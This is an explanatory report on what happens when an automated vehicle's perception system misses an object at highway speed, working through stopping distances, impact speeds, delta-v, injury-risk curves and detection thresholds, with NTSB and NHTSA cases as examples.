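# When an automated vehicle misses an object at highway speed: consequences and how engineers assess them

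## The same recognition error in a photo app and in a truck

An automated vehicle is a car or truck in which software does some or all of the driving. To steer and brake sensibly, the software needs a perception system, which consists of sensors and the programs that locate, identify and track other vehicles, people and things. A missed object (a false negative) is a real object that this system does not report, or reports too late for the vehicle to act on. The system can also make a false detection (a false positive) by reporting an object that is not there or reporting a harmless one as a danger.

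Engineers build this software largely by machine learning. They show a program many labelled examples, the training data, and adjust it until its answers match the labels. Photo apps recognise things in much the same way and make the same errors. For example, an app might leave out a picture of a motorcycle when someone searches their photo library for "motorcycle". The software in a loaded truck travelling at 60 mph would make the same recognition error if it failed to report a motorcycle stopped ahead in the truck's lane.

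The photo app shows its output as a list of pictures on a screen, while the truck's output goes to the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. If the perception system wrongly reports an empty lane, the planner keeps the truck moving at 60 mph without anyone having to act on the error.

A user can correct a photo app's error later, but a truck traveling at 60 mph covers 88 feet every second and would reach a stopped motorcycle 440 feet ahead in five seconds. Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* points out that a loaded truck also takes longer to stop than a car.

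A person usually looks at what a photo app produces. In July 2020 Google Photos filed a picture with no flowers in it under "Flowers", and the user could take it out with a button marked "Remove results", according to *Google Photos*, a page of Microsoft design guidance. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) argue in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that handing doubtful cases to a human works only when there is enough time. When there are only milliseconds to act, they say, the only option is something like a train's dead man's switch, which stops the operation in a reasonable way. A highway emergency lasts seconds, so a driver may be able to step in, but only if they are watching the road. In two fatal crashes in 2024, Ford cars using the company's BlueCruise system drove into stationary vehicles, and neither the drivers nor the system braked, according to Skores (2026) in *NTSB says 'automation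 overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. Some trucks have nobody behind the wheel to step in, including those that the US company Aurora Innovation uses to haul freight on ten routes, as Lockridge (2026) reported in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*.

Most photo app errors are easy to reverse, but a collision can't be undone. According to Google's *Set up and manage your face groups*, users can edit or remove a name attached to a face, although merging two groups of faces is permanent. A bad search result also wastes the time of someone who chose to use the app, while the motorcyclist in the truck's lane never agreed to rely on its software. In the BlueCruise crashes, the people who died were the drivers of the stopped vehicles, and both Ford drivers had minor injuries.

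Photo software can also do harm, even if its ordinary errors are minor. In 2015 Google's photo app labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and eight years later technology companies still feared repeating the mistake, according to The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). The labels insulted the people in the pictures, and correcting them did not undo the insult.

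### Expected loss, hazard and risk

The two errors can be compared by expected loss, which is the error rate multiplied by the average loss per error. The figures below are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Most of the truck's errors involve things it would never have hit, so the example assumes that one error in 1,000 ends in a crash. If a crash costs $5 million, the average loss is $5,000 per error.

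| | Photo library | Loaded truck |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to recognise | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Error rate (assumed) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Number of errors | 100 | 100 |
| Average loss per error (assumed) | $0.01 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss | $1 | $500,000 |

The photo app and the truck's recognition program are both right 99.99% of the time, but an error in the truck costs half a million times as much. To bring the truck's expected loss down to the photo app's one dollar, engineers would have to reduce its error rate from one in 10,000 to one in five billion.

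Accuracy also doesn't show which errors a system makes. Suppose 10 of the truck's 100 errors involve objects in its own lane, each with a 1 in 100 chance of leading to the $5 million crash, and the other 90 involve objects beside the road and cost nothing. The expected loss is still $500,000. A second system that makes 100 errors, 40 of them involving objects in its lane, has the same accuracy but an expected loss of $2 million.

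Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, traces this gap to the way engineers train such programs. Training looks for the program h with the lowest average error over m examples:

(1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input such as an image, yᵢ is the correct answer, and L measures how far the program's answer is from the correct one. L usually depends only on these two answers, so a motorcycle missed in a driveway counts as much as one missed in the lane. Varshney notes that the harm to people may also depend on the input.

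An average also needs many cases to be informative. Google says nearly half a billion people search Google Photos every month, and over that many searches an average describes the service well. It is much less informative about one truck and one motorcycle. Varshney adds a harder problem. The training examples may not represent what the system meets in use, which would put the "1 in 10,000" itself in doubt. Varshney calls this epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that someone could in principle obtain, and distinguishes it from risk, where the probabilities are known. The expected-loss sum accounts for risk but assumes there is no epistemic uncertainty.

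*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out the definitions in the main industry standards. In ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions in road vehicles, harm means physical injury to people, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A hazard is a potential source of harm. The hazard here is therefore the truck failing to brake for an obstacle, not the missed motorcycle itself. The same failure hurts nobody on an empty road, so ISO 26262 pairs each hazard with a driving situation before rating it for severity, exposure and controllability.

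ISO 26262 addresses hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, but a perception system can miss a motorcycle even when every part works as intended. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers that case, called "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. A third standard, UL 4600, also counts damage to property and the environment as losses.

### From sensors to brakes

The truck goes through a chain of steps to brake for the motorcycle, and a failure at any of them can keep it from braking. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described one such chain in detail after a test vehicle run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. It summarises the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

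The Uber vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, had a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) with a range of just over 100 metres, eight radars with ranges of up to 180 metres, and eleven cameras. At 60 mph, a vehicle covers 100 metres in about 3.7 seconds and 180 metres in about 6.7. Perception software combined the sensor data, tracked each object's speed and heading, and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The system then used the object's class and past positions to predict where it would go. If the predicted path crossed the SUV's own, the planner changed the SUV's speed or course through the brakes and steering.

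According to the NTSB, Uber capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the SUV could manage on that road. When a situation called for harder braking, the software held back for one second while it checked the danger or the human operator took over. Uber said it did this to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The delay also applied to real dangers, and any system that brakes on its own has to balance the risk of braking unnecessarily against the risk of braking too late.

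### Who is supposed to be driving

Whether a person can make up for a system failure depends on the level of automation. The engineering body SAE International defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere). NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator, describes them in everyday terms. At Level 2, which this report calls driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed continuously, but the person is still driving and must monitor the road. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, driverless operation, the system does all the driving within a limited service area, and anyone on board is a passenger. NHTSA tells car buyers that every vehicle on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention, whatever its automated features.

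The automation level applies to the feature in use, so one car may operate at different levels on a single trip. The level also describes the role the design expects a person to play, even if the person doesn't play it. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), for example, someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, though a neglectful one. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when it predicts an imminent collision, falls outside the levels because it acts only briefly.

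Uber designed its SUV's system to do all the driving on a mapped route, but the system was still under development, and Uber relied on an operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. The SUV therefore doesn't fit neatly into either of the categories most relevant here.

Engineers judge a missed object differently depending on whether a human driver is expected to correct the system. According to *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024), the yardstick for acceptable risk in driver assistance has been the abilities of a human driver who can overrule the system, but the industry has no settled yardstick from Level 3 upwards. If the system misses a motorcycle at Level 2, the design expects the driver to catch the error, whereas a Level 4 vehicle has to catch it by some other means or hit the motorcycle.

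### Three meanings of "unseen"

People say that an automated vehicle "didn't see" something when quite different things have gone wrong.

Sometimes the sensors never register the object. Their range is limited, a parked van can hide a child, and, as Koopman and Widen note, not every radar pulse produces a return. Later processing cannot recover an object the sensors missed, although a conservative planner can slow the vehicle where the view is poor.

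In other cases the sensors registered the object, but it was unlike the training data. Koopman and Widen imagine a data set with too few people in yellow clothing. A system trained on it might fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a worker directing traffic, or even as a person. Unfamiliar objects are hard to guard against because the system's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. Varshney explains that where a program has seen no examples, its answer depends on assumptions built into the model, and a confidence measure that works well on familiar inputs means little.

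An automated vehicle can also detect an object and then dismiss it. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi following a long articulated bus that detected both halves of the bus, tracked the front one, ignored the rear one and ran into it. The NTSB found that the Uber system in Tempe first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and did not predict that she would be squarely in the SUV's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

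Only some of these dismissals are missed objects in the strict sense. The rear of the bus counts, because the tracking software discarded it. The case of a Waymo driverless taxi is less clear. In May 2024 the car, with no passengers aboard, hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), such a collision could happen when the perception system gave a pole a "low damage score". The software had detected the pole but underestimated the damage from hitting it, so a test of detection alone would have counted this as a success.

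The same recall shows why most single errors on the road do no harm. A low score could lead to a collision only if the pole also stood within the road, the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driving surface, it was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would avoid. Many errors last only a fraction of a second, until the system reassesses the scene and gets it right.

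Gizmodo reported that the Waymo car was moving at 8 mph and that nobody was hurt. Errors at low speed can have worse results. In another case Koopman and Widen describe, a different vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard, hit the pedestrian and stopped. The robotaxi then lost track of the pedestrian underneath it and pulled over to the side of the road, dragging the person with it.

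## From detection distance to impact speed and injury

A perception system may detect an object too late for the vehicle to stop. The outcome then depends largely on the detection distance, which is how far away the object is when the system first detects it with enough confidence for the vehicle to respond. Engineers can use that distance, the vehicle's initial speed and how hard it can brake to calculate the impact speed. They can then use crash statistics to estimate roughly how badly people will be hurt.

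### Stopping distance

A vehicle doesn't slow down at all until the software has confirmed the object and the planner has ordered the brakes on. If that takes t seconds at speed v, the vehicle covers a distance vt. The brakes then have to remove its kinetic energy, ½mv², where m is its mass. A steady deceleration a takes a force of ma, so the energy is gone after a distance of v²/(2a). The total stopping distance is

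d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 60 mph, v is 26.8 metres per second. The examples assume a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4.7 m/s² for a loaded truck and 8 m/s² for a car, both on a dry, level road. The truck travels 13.4 m during the delay and 76.5 m while braking, so it stops in about 90 m. The car stops in about 58 m.

The same truck needs only about 13 m to stop from 20 mph. Tripling the speed triples the distance covered during the delay but multiplies the braking distance by nine.

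If a motorcycle is stopped 440 feet (134 m) ahead, the truck needs 90 m to stop, so the perception system has to confirm the motorcycle within 1.6 seconds.

### Impact speed when the object is confirmed too late

If the detection distance D is shorter than the stopping distance, the vehicle has only D − vt metres left for braking. It hits the object at

√(v² − 2a(D − vt))

Suppose the system confirms a stopped car 50 m ahead. The vehicle travels 13.4 m during the delay, which leaves 36.6 m for braking. The truck hits the stopped car at √(719 − 2 × 4.7 × 36.6) = 19.4 m/s, or about 43 mph. The automated car, with its stronger brakes, hits it at about 26 mph. If the detection distance D is less than vt, the distance traveled during the delay, the vehicle hits at full speed without braking.

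| Detection distance | Truck's impact speed | Car's impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 53 mph | 48 mph |
| 50 m | 43 mph | 26 mph |
| 70 m | 31 mph | stops in time |
| 80 m | 22 mph | stops in time |
| 90 m | stops in time | stops in time |

Braking takes off most of the speed near the end of the stop. With detection at 50 m, the truck uses almost half of its braking distance before impact but loses little more than a quarter of its speed. A detection that comes only slightly late can therefore still end in a hard collision. With detection at 80 m, the truck is just 10 m short of the distance it needs to stop, and it hits at 22 mph.

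The impact speed is also sensitive to the braking rate. A car that could brake at 1 g (9.8 m/s², the acceleration of gravity) would hit the object 50 m away at less than 3 mph instead of 26 mph.

### Checking the truck's brakes against the US standard

The assumed 4.7 m/s² is close to what US law requires of new trucks. Under Standard No. 121 (49 CFR 571.121), most loaded tractors (the front units of articulated trucks) must be able to stop from 60 mph within 250 feet (76 m), which takes an average deceleration of 4.7 m/s². The heaviest must stop within 310 feet (94 m). Transport Canada's *Technical Standards Document No. 121, Revision 5* (2025), which reproduces the US standard as revised in July 2022, has the same limits.

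The distance in the standard starts where the brake control begins to move. It therefore includes the time that air pressure takes to build up in the brakes, but not the time that software takes to recognise an object. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems* (2013) gives the formula behind the limits for lower speeds:

S = ½V₀tᵣ + V₀²/(2a) − atᵣ²/24

V₀ is the initial speed, tᵣ is the time the pressure takes to rise (0.45 seconds), and a is the steady deceleration after that. The formula assumes that braking builds up evenly during tᵣ. For a 250-foot stop from 60 mph, it gives a steady deceleration of about 5.1 m/s², a little above the average for the whole stop, because braking is weaker in the first half-second. When NHTSA tested a tractor, the deceleration varied during the stop and rose slightly towards the end, but the formula still predicted stopping distances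 well for stops from 30 mph and above.

Some trucks stop in less distance than the limit allows. A manufacturers' association sent NHTSA results for six tractors that stopped from 60 mph in 219 to 224 feet, an average deceleration of about 5.3 m/s². NHTSA could not tell how many attempts each tractor had made, which matters because a tractor passes if it meets the limit once in six stops.

Trucks can also need more distance to stop. NHTSA chose its own test tractor because it had earlier stopped in 249 feet, but when staff prepared it for the new tests, it needed about 295 feet. Mass cancels out of the stopping formula only if braking force grows with it. This tractor's brakes were not strong enough to lock all the wheels, so any extra load lengthened the stop, and staff had to remove weight to bring the distance back to 250 feet.

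The test conditions are also easier than those on a highway in some respects, since the surface is dry and has high grip. The tractor pulls a trailer with no brakes and only a light load on its axle, so that the test measures the tractor alone. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems* (2009) cautions that the result does not directly reflect how a complete truck stops on the road. A real trailer adds its own brakes but also far more weight, and Transport Canada's text allows an ordinary trailer 0.60 seconds to build up brake pressure, compared with 0.45 for the tractor. If one part of the main air brake system fails, the standard allows an unloaded tractor up to 720 feet (219 m) to stop.

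In 2009, NHTSA cut the stopping distance allowed for a loaded tractor from 355 feet to 250, with deadlines in 2011 and 2013. A truck that just met the old limit would hit the object confirmed at 50 m while traveling about 49 mph, compared with 43 mph under the new limit. NHTSA estimated that the shorter distance would save 227 lives a year once every tractor had the better brakes.

### Wet roads, slopes and slower decisions

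Water on the road reduces tyre friction, which limits how hard a vehicle can brake. The maximum deceleration is roughly the friction coefficient multiplied by g. Standard No. 121 includes a test on a wet surface with a peak coefficient of 0.55, where no vehicle could brake much harder than 5.4 m/s². The test checks that a truck stays in its lane when braking on a curve from 30 mph or less. The standard sets no stopping distance for wet roads. The table below assumes 3.5 m/s² for a loaded truck in the wet.

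On a 5% downhill slope, gravity reduces the vehicle's braking deceleration by about 0.5 m/s². The table also shows a 1.5-second delay, which includes a one-second hold like the one Uber programmed into its test vehicle.

| Loaded truck at 60 mph | Stopping distance | Impact speed if confirmed at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, level, 0.5 s delay | 90 m | 43 mph |
| 5% downhill | 99 m | 45 mph |
| Wet road | 116 m | 48 mph |
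| 1.5 s delay | 117 m | 56 mph |
| All three together | 160 m | 57 mph |

The wet road and the longer delay add about the same stopping distance, but the delay does far more harm when the object is close, because the truck travels 40 of the 50 metres before it starts to slow.

Rain also removes much of a car's advantage. With an assumed deceleration of 5 m/s² on a wet road, the car needs 85 m to stop. If the object is confirmed at 50 m, the car hits it at about 42 mph, compared with 26 mph on a dry road.

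### Whether sensors see far enough

Aurora's *Detecting and avoiding a ladder in the road* reports that the company's driverless system recognised a ladder on the road from more than 150 m away and steered the truck around it. A truck at 60 mph on a dry road needs 90 m to stop, so detection at 150 m would leave it about 60 m, or a little over two seconds, to choose between braking and changing lanes.

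Aurora doesn't give the truck's speed, and the margin depends heavily on it. At 70 mph the stopping distance grows to about 120 m on a dry road and 156 m on a wet one, so on a wet road the truck could not stop within the 150 m. The ladder detection is also a single success that the company chose to publish. A safety assessment would need data on how often the system detects ladders this early and how short the detection distance is when it performs badly.

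Detection distance is usually shorter than the range of the sensors, because the software needs enough data to decide that something is there. *Sensor Fusion* (Schoettle, 2017) gives the typical ranges at the time as about 250 m for radar, 200 m for lidar and 150 m for a single camera. All three exceed the 90 m the truck needs, but the software may not confirm an object from a faint return at 200 m until the truck is much closer.

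Human drivers don't always see far enough either. Schoettle estimated that a driver using low-beam headlights at night can realistically see a pedestrian or an object in the road from about 75 m away. A truck driver who saw something at 75 m and took 1.5 seconds to start braking would hit it at about 44 mph. The driver or the software can avoid this by driving more slowly when visibility is limited.

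### From impact speed to delta-v

Delta-v, the change in a vehicle's velocity during a collision, is a better measure than impact speed alone of how violently the collision throws people about. It depends on the masses of both vehicles.

Total momentum, which is mass times velocity, stays the same in a collision. If a vehicle of mass m₁ moving at speed v hits a stopped vehicle of mass m₂ and the two move off together, their shared speed is m₁v/(m₁ + m₂). The stopped vehicle's delta-v equals this shared speed, or is slightly higher if the vehicles bounce apart.

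When a 36,300 kg (80,000-pound) truck hits a stopped 1,800 kg car at 60 mph, the car's speed changes by about 57 mph and the truck's by less than 3 mph. If another 1,800 kg car hit the stopped car at the same speed, each car's speed would change by 30 mph.

Emptying the truck reduces the car's change in speed only a little. At an assumed 15,000 kg, the empty truck still changes the car's speed by about 54 mph because it is more than eight times as heavy as the car.

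A loaded truck's greater weight adds to the effect of its weaker braking. When the system confirms the stopped car at 50 m, the truck hits it at 43 mph and causes it a delta-v of 41 mph. An 1,800 kg car whose system confirms it at the same distance hits at 26 mph and causes a delta-v of 13 mph, about a third as much.

At 60 mph the truck has about 13 megajoules of kinetic energy and the car about 0.65. In the 60 mph collision, only about 0.6 megajoules of the truck's energy goes into crushing metal, twice the figure for two equal cars. The truck and the wreck in front of it leave the collision at 57 mph with the other 12 megajoules or so, and keep moving until the brakes or something else stops them.

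People in the lighter vehicle suffer most of the harm. According to NHTSA, 75% of those who died in US crashes involving large trucks in 2006 were in another vehicle, and 16% were in the truck. According to Mroz, collisions between cars and heavy goods vehicles account for roughly 14 to 16% of all car occupant deaths in the European Union and the United States. In one of the two most common types, a truck runs into the back of a car on a highway, which is also what happens when an automated truck fails to detect a stopped car.

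### Injury-risk curves

An injury-risk curve gives the probability of an injury at each speed. To draw one, researchers collect crashes for which they know both the speed and the outcome. They label each case as a serious injury or not, and usually fit a logistic function:

P(v) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁v))

The constants β₀ and β₁ come from the data, and β₁ determines how steeply the risk rises. "Serious" generally means a score of at least 3 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (most severe).

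Doecke, Baldock and colleagues (2020), in *Impact speed and the risk of serious injury in vehicle crashes*, fitted such curves to 1,274 light vehicles in US crashes from 2011 to 2015. They took the impact speeds from event data recorders, devices in the vehicles that store speed and braking just before a crash. The risk of serious injury reached 1% at these speeds:

| Type of impact | Impact speed at 1% risk |
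|---|---|
| Head-on | 28 km/h (17 mph) |
| Side | 51 km/h (32 mph) |
| Front | 64 km/h (40 mph) |
| Rear | 67 km/h (42 mph) |

In *The relationship between speed and the risk of serious injury*, Doecke (2023) attributes part of the extra danger of head-on crashes to the larger share of a vehicle's travel speed that becomes delta-v, the sudden change in velocity.

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) uses this research to estimate what late braking could achieve. It starts from a US rule that will require automatic emergency braking in most new cars from September 2029 to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph. If braking takes 0.2 seconds to reach 1 g, a car at 62 mph must start braking at least 146 feet (44.5 m) away. A car that braked from the same distance at 74 mph, about the speed of the Ford in one of the BlueCruise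 crashes, would still hit the stopped vehicle, but at about 39 mph. The risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision would fall from about 76% to less than 1%.

The formula for impact speed gives a similar answer. The result is 42 mph if the 0.2 seconds count as pure delay and 38 mph if braking force rises evenly during that time.

A logistic curve through the 76% figure and the 1% threshold gives a rough estimate of the risk between them. On this curve, the odds of serious injury double about every 4 mph, and the risk is roughly 5% at 50 mph and a little over 20% at 60 mph. Reducing impact speed from 60 to 50 mph therefore removes most of the risk.

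These numbers apply to collisions between light vehicles, so the same curve can't be used for a truck. A loaded truck that hits a stopped car at 39 mph gives it a delta-v of about 37 mph. A car as heavy as the stopped one would have to hit it at 74 mph to do the same. By that measure, an impact at the speed that looks nearly harmless in the NTSB's example is as severe as the original crash if the striking vehicle is a truck.

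Curves based on delta-v avoid this problem, though they have others. *Serious Injury in Very-Low and Very-High Speed Rear Impacts* (2008) examined people in the front seats of light vehicles hit from behind, using US data from 1991 to 2004. Below a delta-v of 30 mph, 0.24% of them had serious injuries. Two-thirds of the rear impacts had a delta-v of 15 mph or less, so the risk at 29 mph must be well above that average, and it is higher still at the 41 or 57 mph that a truck can cause.

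Injury risk can also be plotted against travel speed, the speed before anyone brakes. *Travel speed and the risk of serious injury in vehicle crashes* (Doecke, Dutschke and colleagues, 2021) found that the risk in rear impacts reached 1% at a travel speed of 96 km/h (60 mph), compared with an impact speed of 67 km/h, probably because many drivers slow down before they hit. A vehicle that never detects an object does not slow down for it, so at 96 km/h the travel-speed curve would give a risk of about 1%, while the impact-speed curve gives about 20%.

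*Effect of ESC (electronic stability control) on tree and pole impacts* (Viano, Parenteau and Teoh, 2024) describes the US database behind most of these figures. Field teams investigated about 5,000 crashes a year, generally ones in which a vehicle had to be towed away. Crashes that needed no tow are mostly absent, so the curves probably overstate the risk at low speeds. From 2009 the teams also left out vehicles ten or more model years old, which may make the curves understate the risk for people in old cars. With 1,274 vehicles split among four types of impact, there can't have been many at 74 mph, so the 76% figure is probably much less certain than the 1% thresholds.

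Studies can also disagree considerably. A common rule of thumb in road safety is that a head-on crash at 30 km/h carries about a 10% risk of serious injury, but Doecke and colleagues found a risk of about 1%. Engineers still need a curve relating impact speed to injury risk. *Impact Speed and Injury Risk* (Yamaguchi and Katsumata, 2013), for example, analysed US and Japanese crashes to help set the speed boundaries between severity classes in ISO 26262.

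### Pedestrians

A vehicle's mass hardly affects a pedestrian's delta-v. An 1,800 kg car that hits an 80 kg person passes on about 96% of its speed, and a loaded truck passes on nearly all of it. Researchers therefore base pedestrian curves mainly on impact speed, as Campolettano notes in a paper on pedestrian injury. The truck is still more dangerous in the 50 m example because it hits the pedestrian at 43 mph, while the car does so at 26 mph.

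Both speeds are high for a person outside a car. As a rule of thumb, pedestrians face a 10% risk of serious injury at about 20 km/h (12 mph), while people in cars reach that risk at a higher speed.

These curves also need careful sampling. *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013) used US crashes from 1994 to 1998, drawn from a study that included too many severely injured and killed pedestrians, and weighted the data to correct for this. For example, if a database holds every death but only one in ten minor injuries, each minor injury has to count ten times, or the estimated risk will be far too high.

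The study covered cars, vans, sport utility vehicles and light trucks, so it provides no data on heavy trucks. A vehicle's shape determines which part of the body it hits. In the German crashes that Campolettano cites, the front of the vehicle caused most leg injuries, while head injuries came most often from the windshield. A tall truck front would strike the chest or head directly and could push the person under the wheels. About 88% of the German collisions caused moderate injuries at worst, but that figure covers all speeds and can't be used to predict injuries at highway speed.

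### Debris, swerving and second collisions

Delta-v is a poor measure of the danger from debris. A loaded truck that runs over a 10 kg ladder at 60 mph loses less than 0.02 mph, and the people inside may hardly notice. The ladder could still cut a tyre or a brake line, or fly into the path of a motorcycle. Whether the truck should brake for, steer around or drive over an object depends on what the object is, so the perception system needs to identify objects as well as detect them.

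Steering around an object brings its own danger, especially for a truck with a high load. In a turn or a swerve, a vehicle begins to tip when its sideways acceleration exceeds

g × (half the distance between its left and right wheels) / (height of its centre of gravity)

If half the track width is assumed to be 0.95 m and the centre of gravity 2.2 m high, a loaded truck tips at a lateral acceleration of about 0.43 g. Real trucks tip at somewhat lower accelerations because their tyres and suspension flex. For a car, values of 0.75 m and 0.55 m give about 1.4 g, which is more than ordinary tyres can grip, so on a flat road a car normally slides before it rolls.

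The truck therefore has to change lanes gently. If it keeps its sideways acceleration below 3 m/s² and moves over one 12-foot lane in a smooth curve, the manoeuvre takes about 2.8 seconds. Including the half-second delay, the truck travels 88 m at 60 mph, only 2 m less than it needs to stop. A truck that detects an object too late to stop will usually also be too late to swerve safely, and the next lane may not be empty.

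Cars can also crash when drivers swerve to avoid an obstacle. Just before the BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia, another driver swerved around the same stopped vehicles, lost control and hit the barriers on both sides of the road, according to the NTSB.

The first impact may also cause others. In Philadelphia, the Ford pushed one stopped car into a second, and both then hit a car passing in the next lane. A truck can do this with much more force because it keeps most of its energy after hitting a car.

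Even successful braking can put the vehicles behind at risk. A car that brakes hard from 60 mph stops in 58 m, while a loaded truck following it needs 90 m. If both react at the same moment, the truck needs a gap of at least 32 m to avoid hitting the car. If the truck reacts a second later, it needs a gap of 58 m. The truck needs the same gap when the car brakes for an object that isn't there.

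## How a perception system misses an object

The detection distance in these calculations depends on every step from the sensors to the planner. The system can lose an object while sensing it, recognising it, combining data from different sensors, tracking it over time or planning a path.

### What the sensors register

Highway speed makes objects harder to detect because the truck has to detect them while they are still far away and small. At 150 m, an object 0.3 m wide, such as a small crate, spans 0.3/150 = 0.002 radians, or about 0.11 degrees. On a camera with an assumed resolution of 30 pixels per degree, the crate is about 3 pixels wide. A truck at 20 mph needs only 13 m to stop, and at that distance the same crate is about 40 pixels wide.

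Some trucks carry sharper cameras. In *TruckDrive*, Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues (2026) describe a data set they recorded with one such truck, mostly on US highways. The truck's cameras have 3,848 pixels across 52.8 degrees, or about 73 per degree, so the crate would be about 8 pixels wide. But the camera-based models they tested needed too much computing power at full resolution. Shrinking the images threefold makes the crate about 3 pixels wide again.

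Lidar can also miss a small object at long range, because the object can fall between its scan lines. The truck's long-range lidar has about 100 scan lines across a vertical field of view of 30 degrees. If the lines are evenly spaced, they are 0.79 m apart at 150 m, and a crate 0.3 m high falls between two of them in about six scans out of ten. The gaps don't shrink to 0.3 m until the crate is 57 m away, and the loaded truck needs 90 m to stop from 60 mph. Some lidars can narrow their field of view to put the lines closer together. *How Do Autonomous Trucks “See” the World?* (Park, 2022) describes one that narrows its vertical field of view from 25 degrees to 5 at higher speeds.

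Ghilotti and colleagues trained existing detectors on their data and scored them by distance:

| Distance | Best detector in camera images | 3D detector, camera only | 3D detector, lidar and camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 m | 63.9% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| 50–150 m | 54.6% | 11.1% | 22.8% |
| 150–250 m | 43.2% | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| Over 250 m | 15.3% | – | – |

These figures are average precision, which drops when a detector misses objects, reports false ones or puts them in the wrong place, so they are not the share of objects found. The 3D detectors have the harder task of placing each object in space, and beyond 150 m the camera-only one almost never succeeded.

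Weather and light reduce the range further. Fog scatters light, which lowers the contrast of camera images and weakens lidar returns, while radar waves pass through it more easily. A low sun can wash out part of an image. In the dark, a camera depends on headlights and on any lights the object has. According to the NTSB, the owner's manual for the Ford model in the BlueCruise crashes warns that detection of vehicles without tail lights is limited at night. Radar doesn't need light, but it has to separate objects from background clutter, commonly with a constant false alarm rate filter, which *Anchor-Based AI Approach for Pre-Crash Object Detection Utilizing Micro-Doppler Signatures* (2026) describes. The filter picks out peaks in the signal, so it may remove a weak echo beside a steel barrier.

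Other vehicles can also hide an object. Suppose a truck follows two seconds behind a van, and the van swerves one second before it would hit a stopped car. Ignoring the van's length, the truck is three seconds from the stopped car when the car comes into view. At 60 mph that is 80 m, which is 10 m less than the truck needs to stop. At 30 mph, three seconds would be more than enough, because the truck could stop within the distance it travels in two seconds.

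After a sensing failure, the raw recording contains few or no pixels, laser points or echoes from the object. Investigators can check this only if the vehicle saved the raw data. The Ford in the Philadelphia crash saved one image per second, at 120 by 160 pixels.

### Objects outside the detector's list

A typical detector picks out regions that might contain an object and scores each one against a fixed list of classes, such as car, truck, pedestrian and cone, plus "background". In many designs the scores add up to 1. A ladder might score 0.25 as a cone, a total of 0.05 across the other object classes and 0.70 as background, so the detector would report nothing.

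A ladder is also hard to detect because it is mostly gaps, and many laser pulses pass between the rungs and hit the road behind it. Sensors easily pick up an overturned truck because it is large, but it shows its roof or underside, and the detector may have learned to recognise trucks by their rear doors and wheels. It could give the truck a low confidence score or label it as a wall. A fallen load has no standard shape, and the detector may classify a crate as something harmless, such as a plastic bag.

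Developers can add a general class for such things. Ghilotti and colleagues grouped their 85 classes into nine, one of which covers cones, potholes, lost cargo and other debris. The detector still has to learn that class from examples.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested how driving models cope with unfamiliar objects in CARLA, a driving simulator. The two routes in each of its 100 pairs had the same location and traffic and differed in one thing, such as an animal replacing a pedestrian. Two models that output the objects they detect were more likely to react correctly to animals with human-like legs, such as deer and zebras, and often misclassified or ignored pigs and crocodiles. When the researchers parked ordinary cars at odd angles, the same two models often output them at the usual angle. An overturned truck differs from the training data far more than a car parked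 at an angle does.

A miss caused by an unfamiliar object is easy to spot in recorded data. The object is plain in the camera image or the lidar points, but the list of reported objects omits it or gives it the wrong label. Higher speed leaves less time for a later, closer view to correct the error, although a closer view may not help if the detector has never learned the object.

### The confidence threshold

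The system acts on a detection only if its score exceeds a confidence threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed objects but increases false detections. All figures in the example below are assumptions, and a missed object counts as 100 times as bad as a false detection. The last two columns give the total loss for 10,000 things that the sensors register.

| Threshold | Real obstacles missed | Harmless things reported | Loss if 100 are real obstacles | Loss if 1 is a real obstacle |
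|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 3% | 497 | 302 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.5% | 1,050 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 35% | 0.03% | 3,503 | 38 |

The lowest detection threshold is best when obstacles are common, but when they are rare it would produce about 300 false detections for every real obstacle. The highest threshold is then best, even though it misses a third of the obstacles. On a highway, signs, bridges and shadows far outnumber stopped vehicles in the lane, so designers have a reason to set the threshold high.

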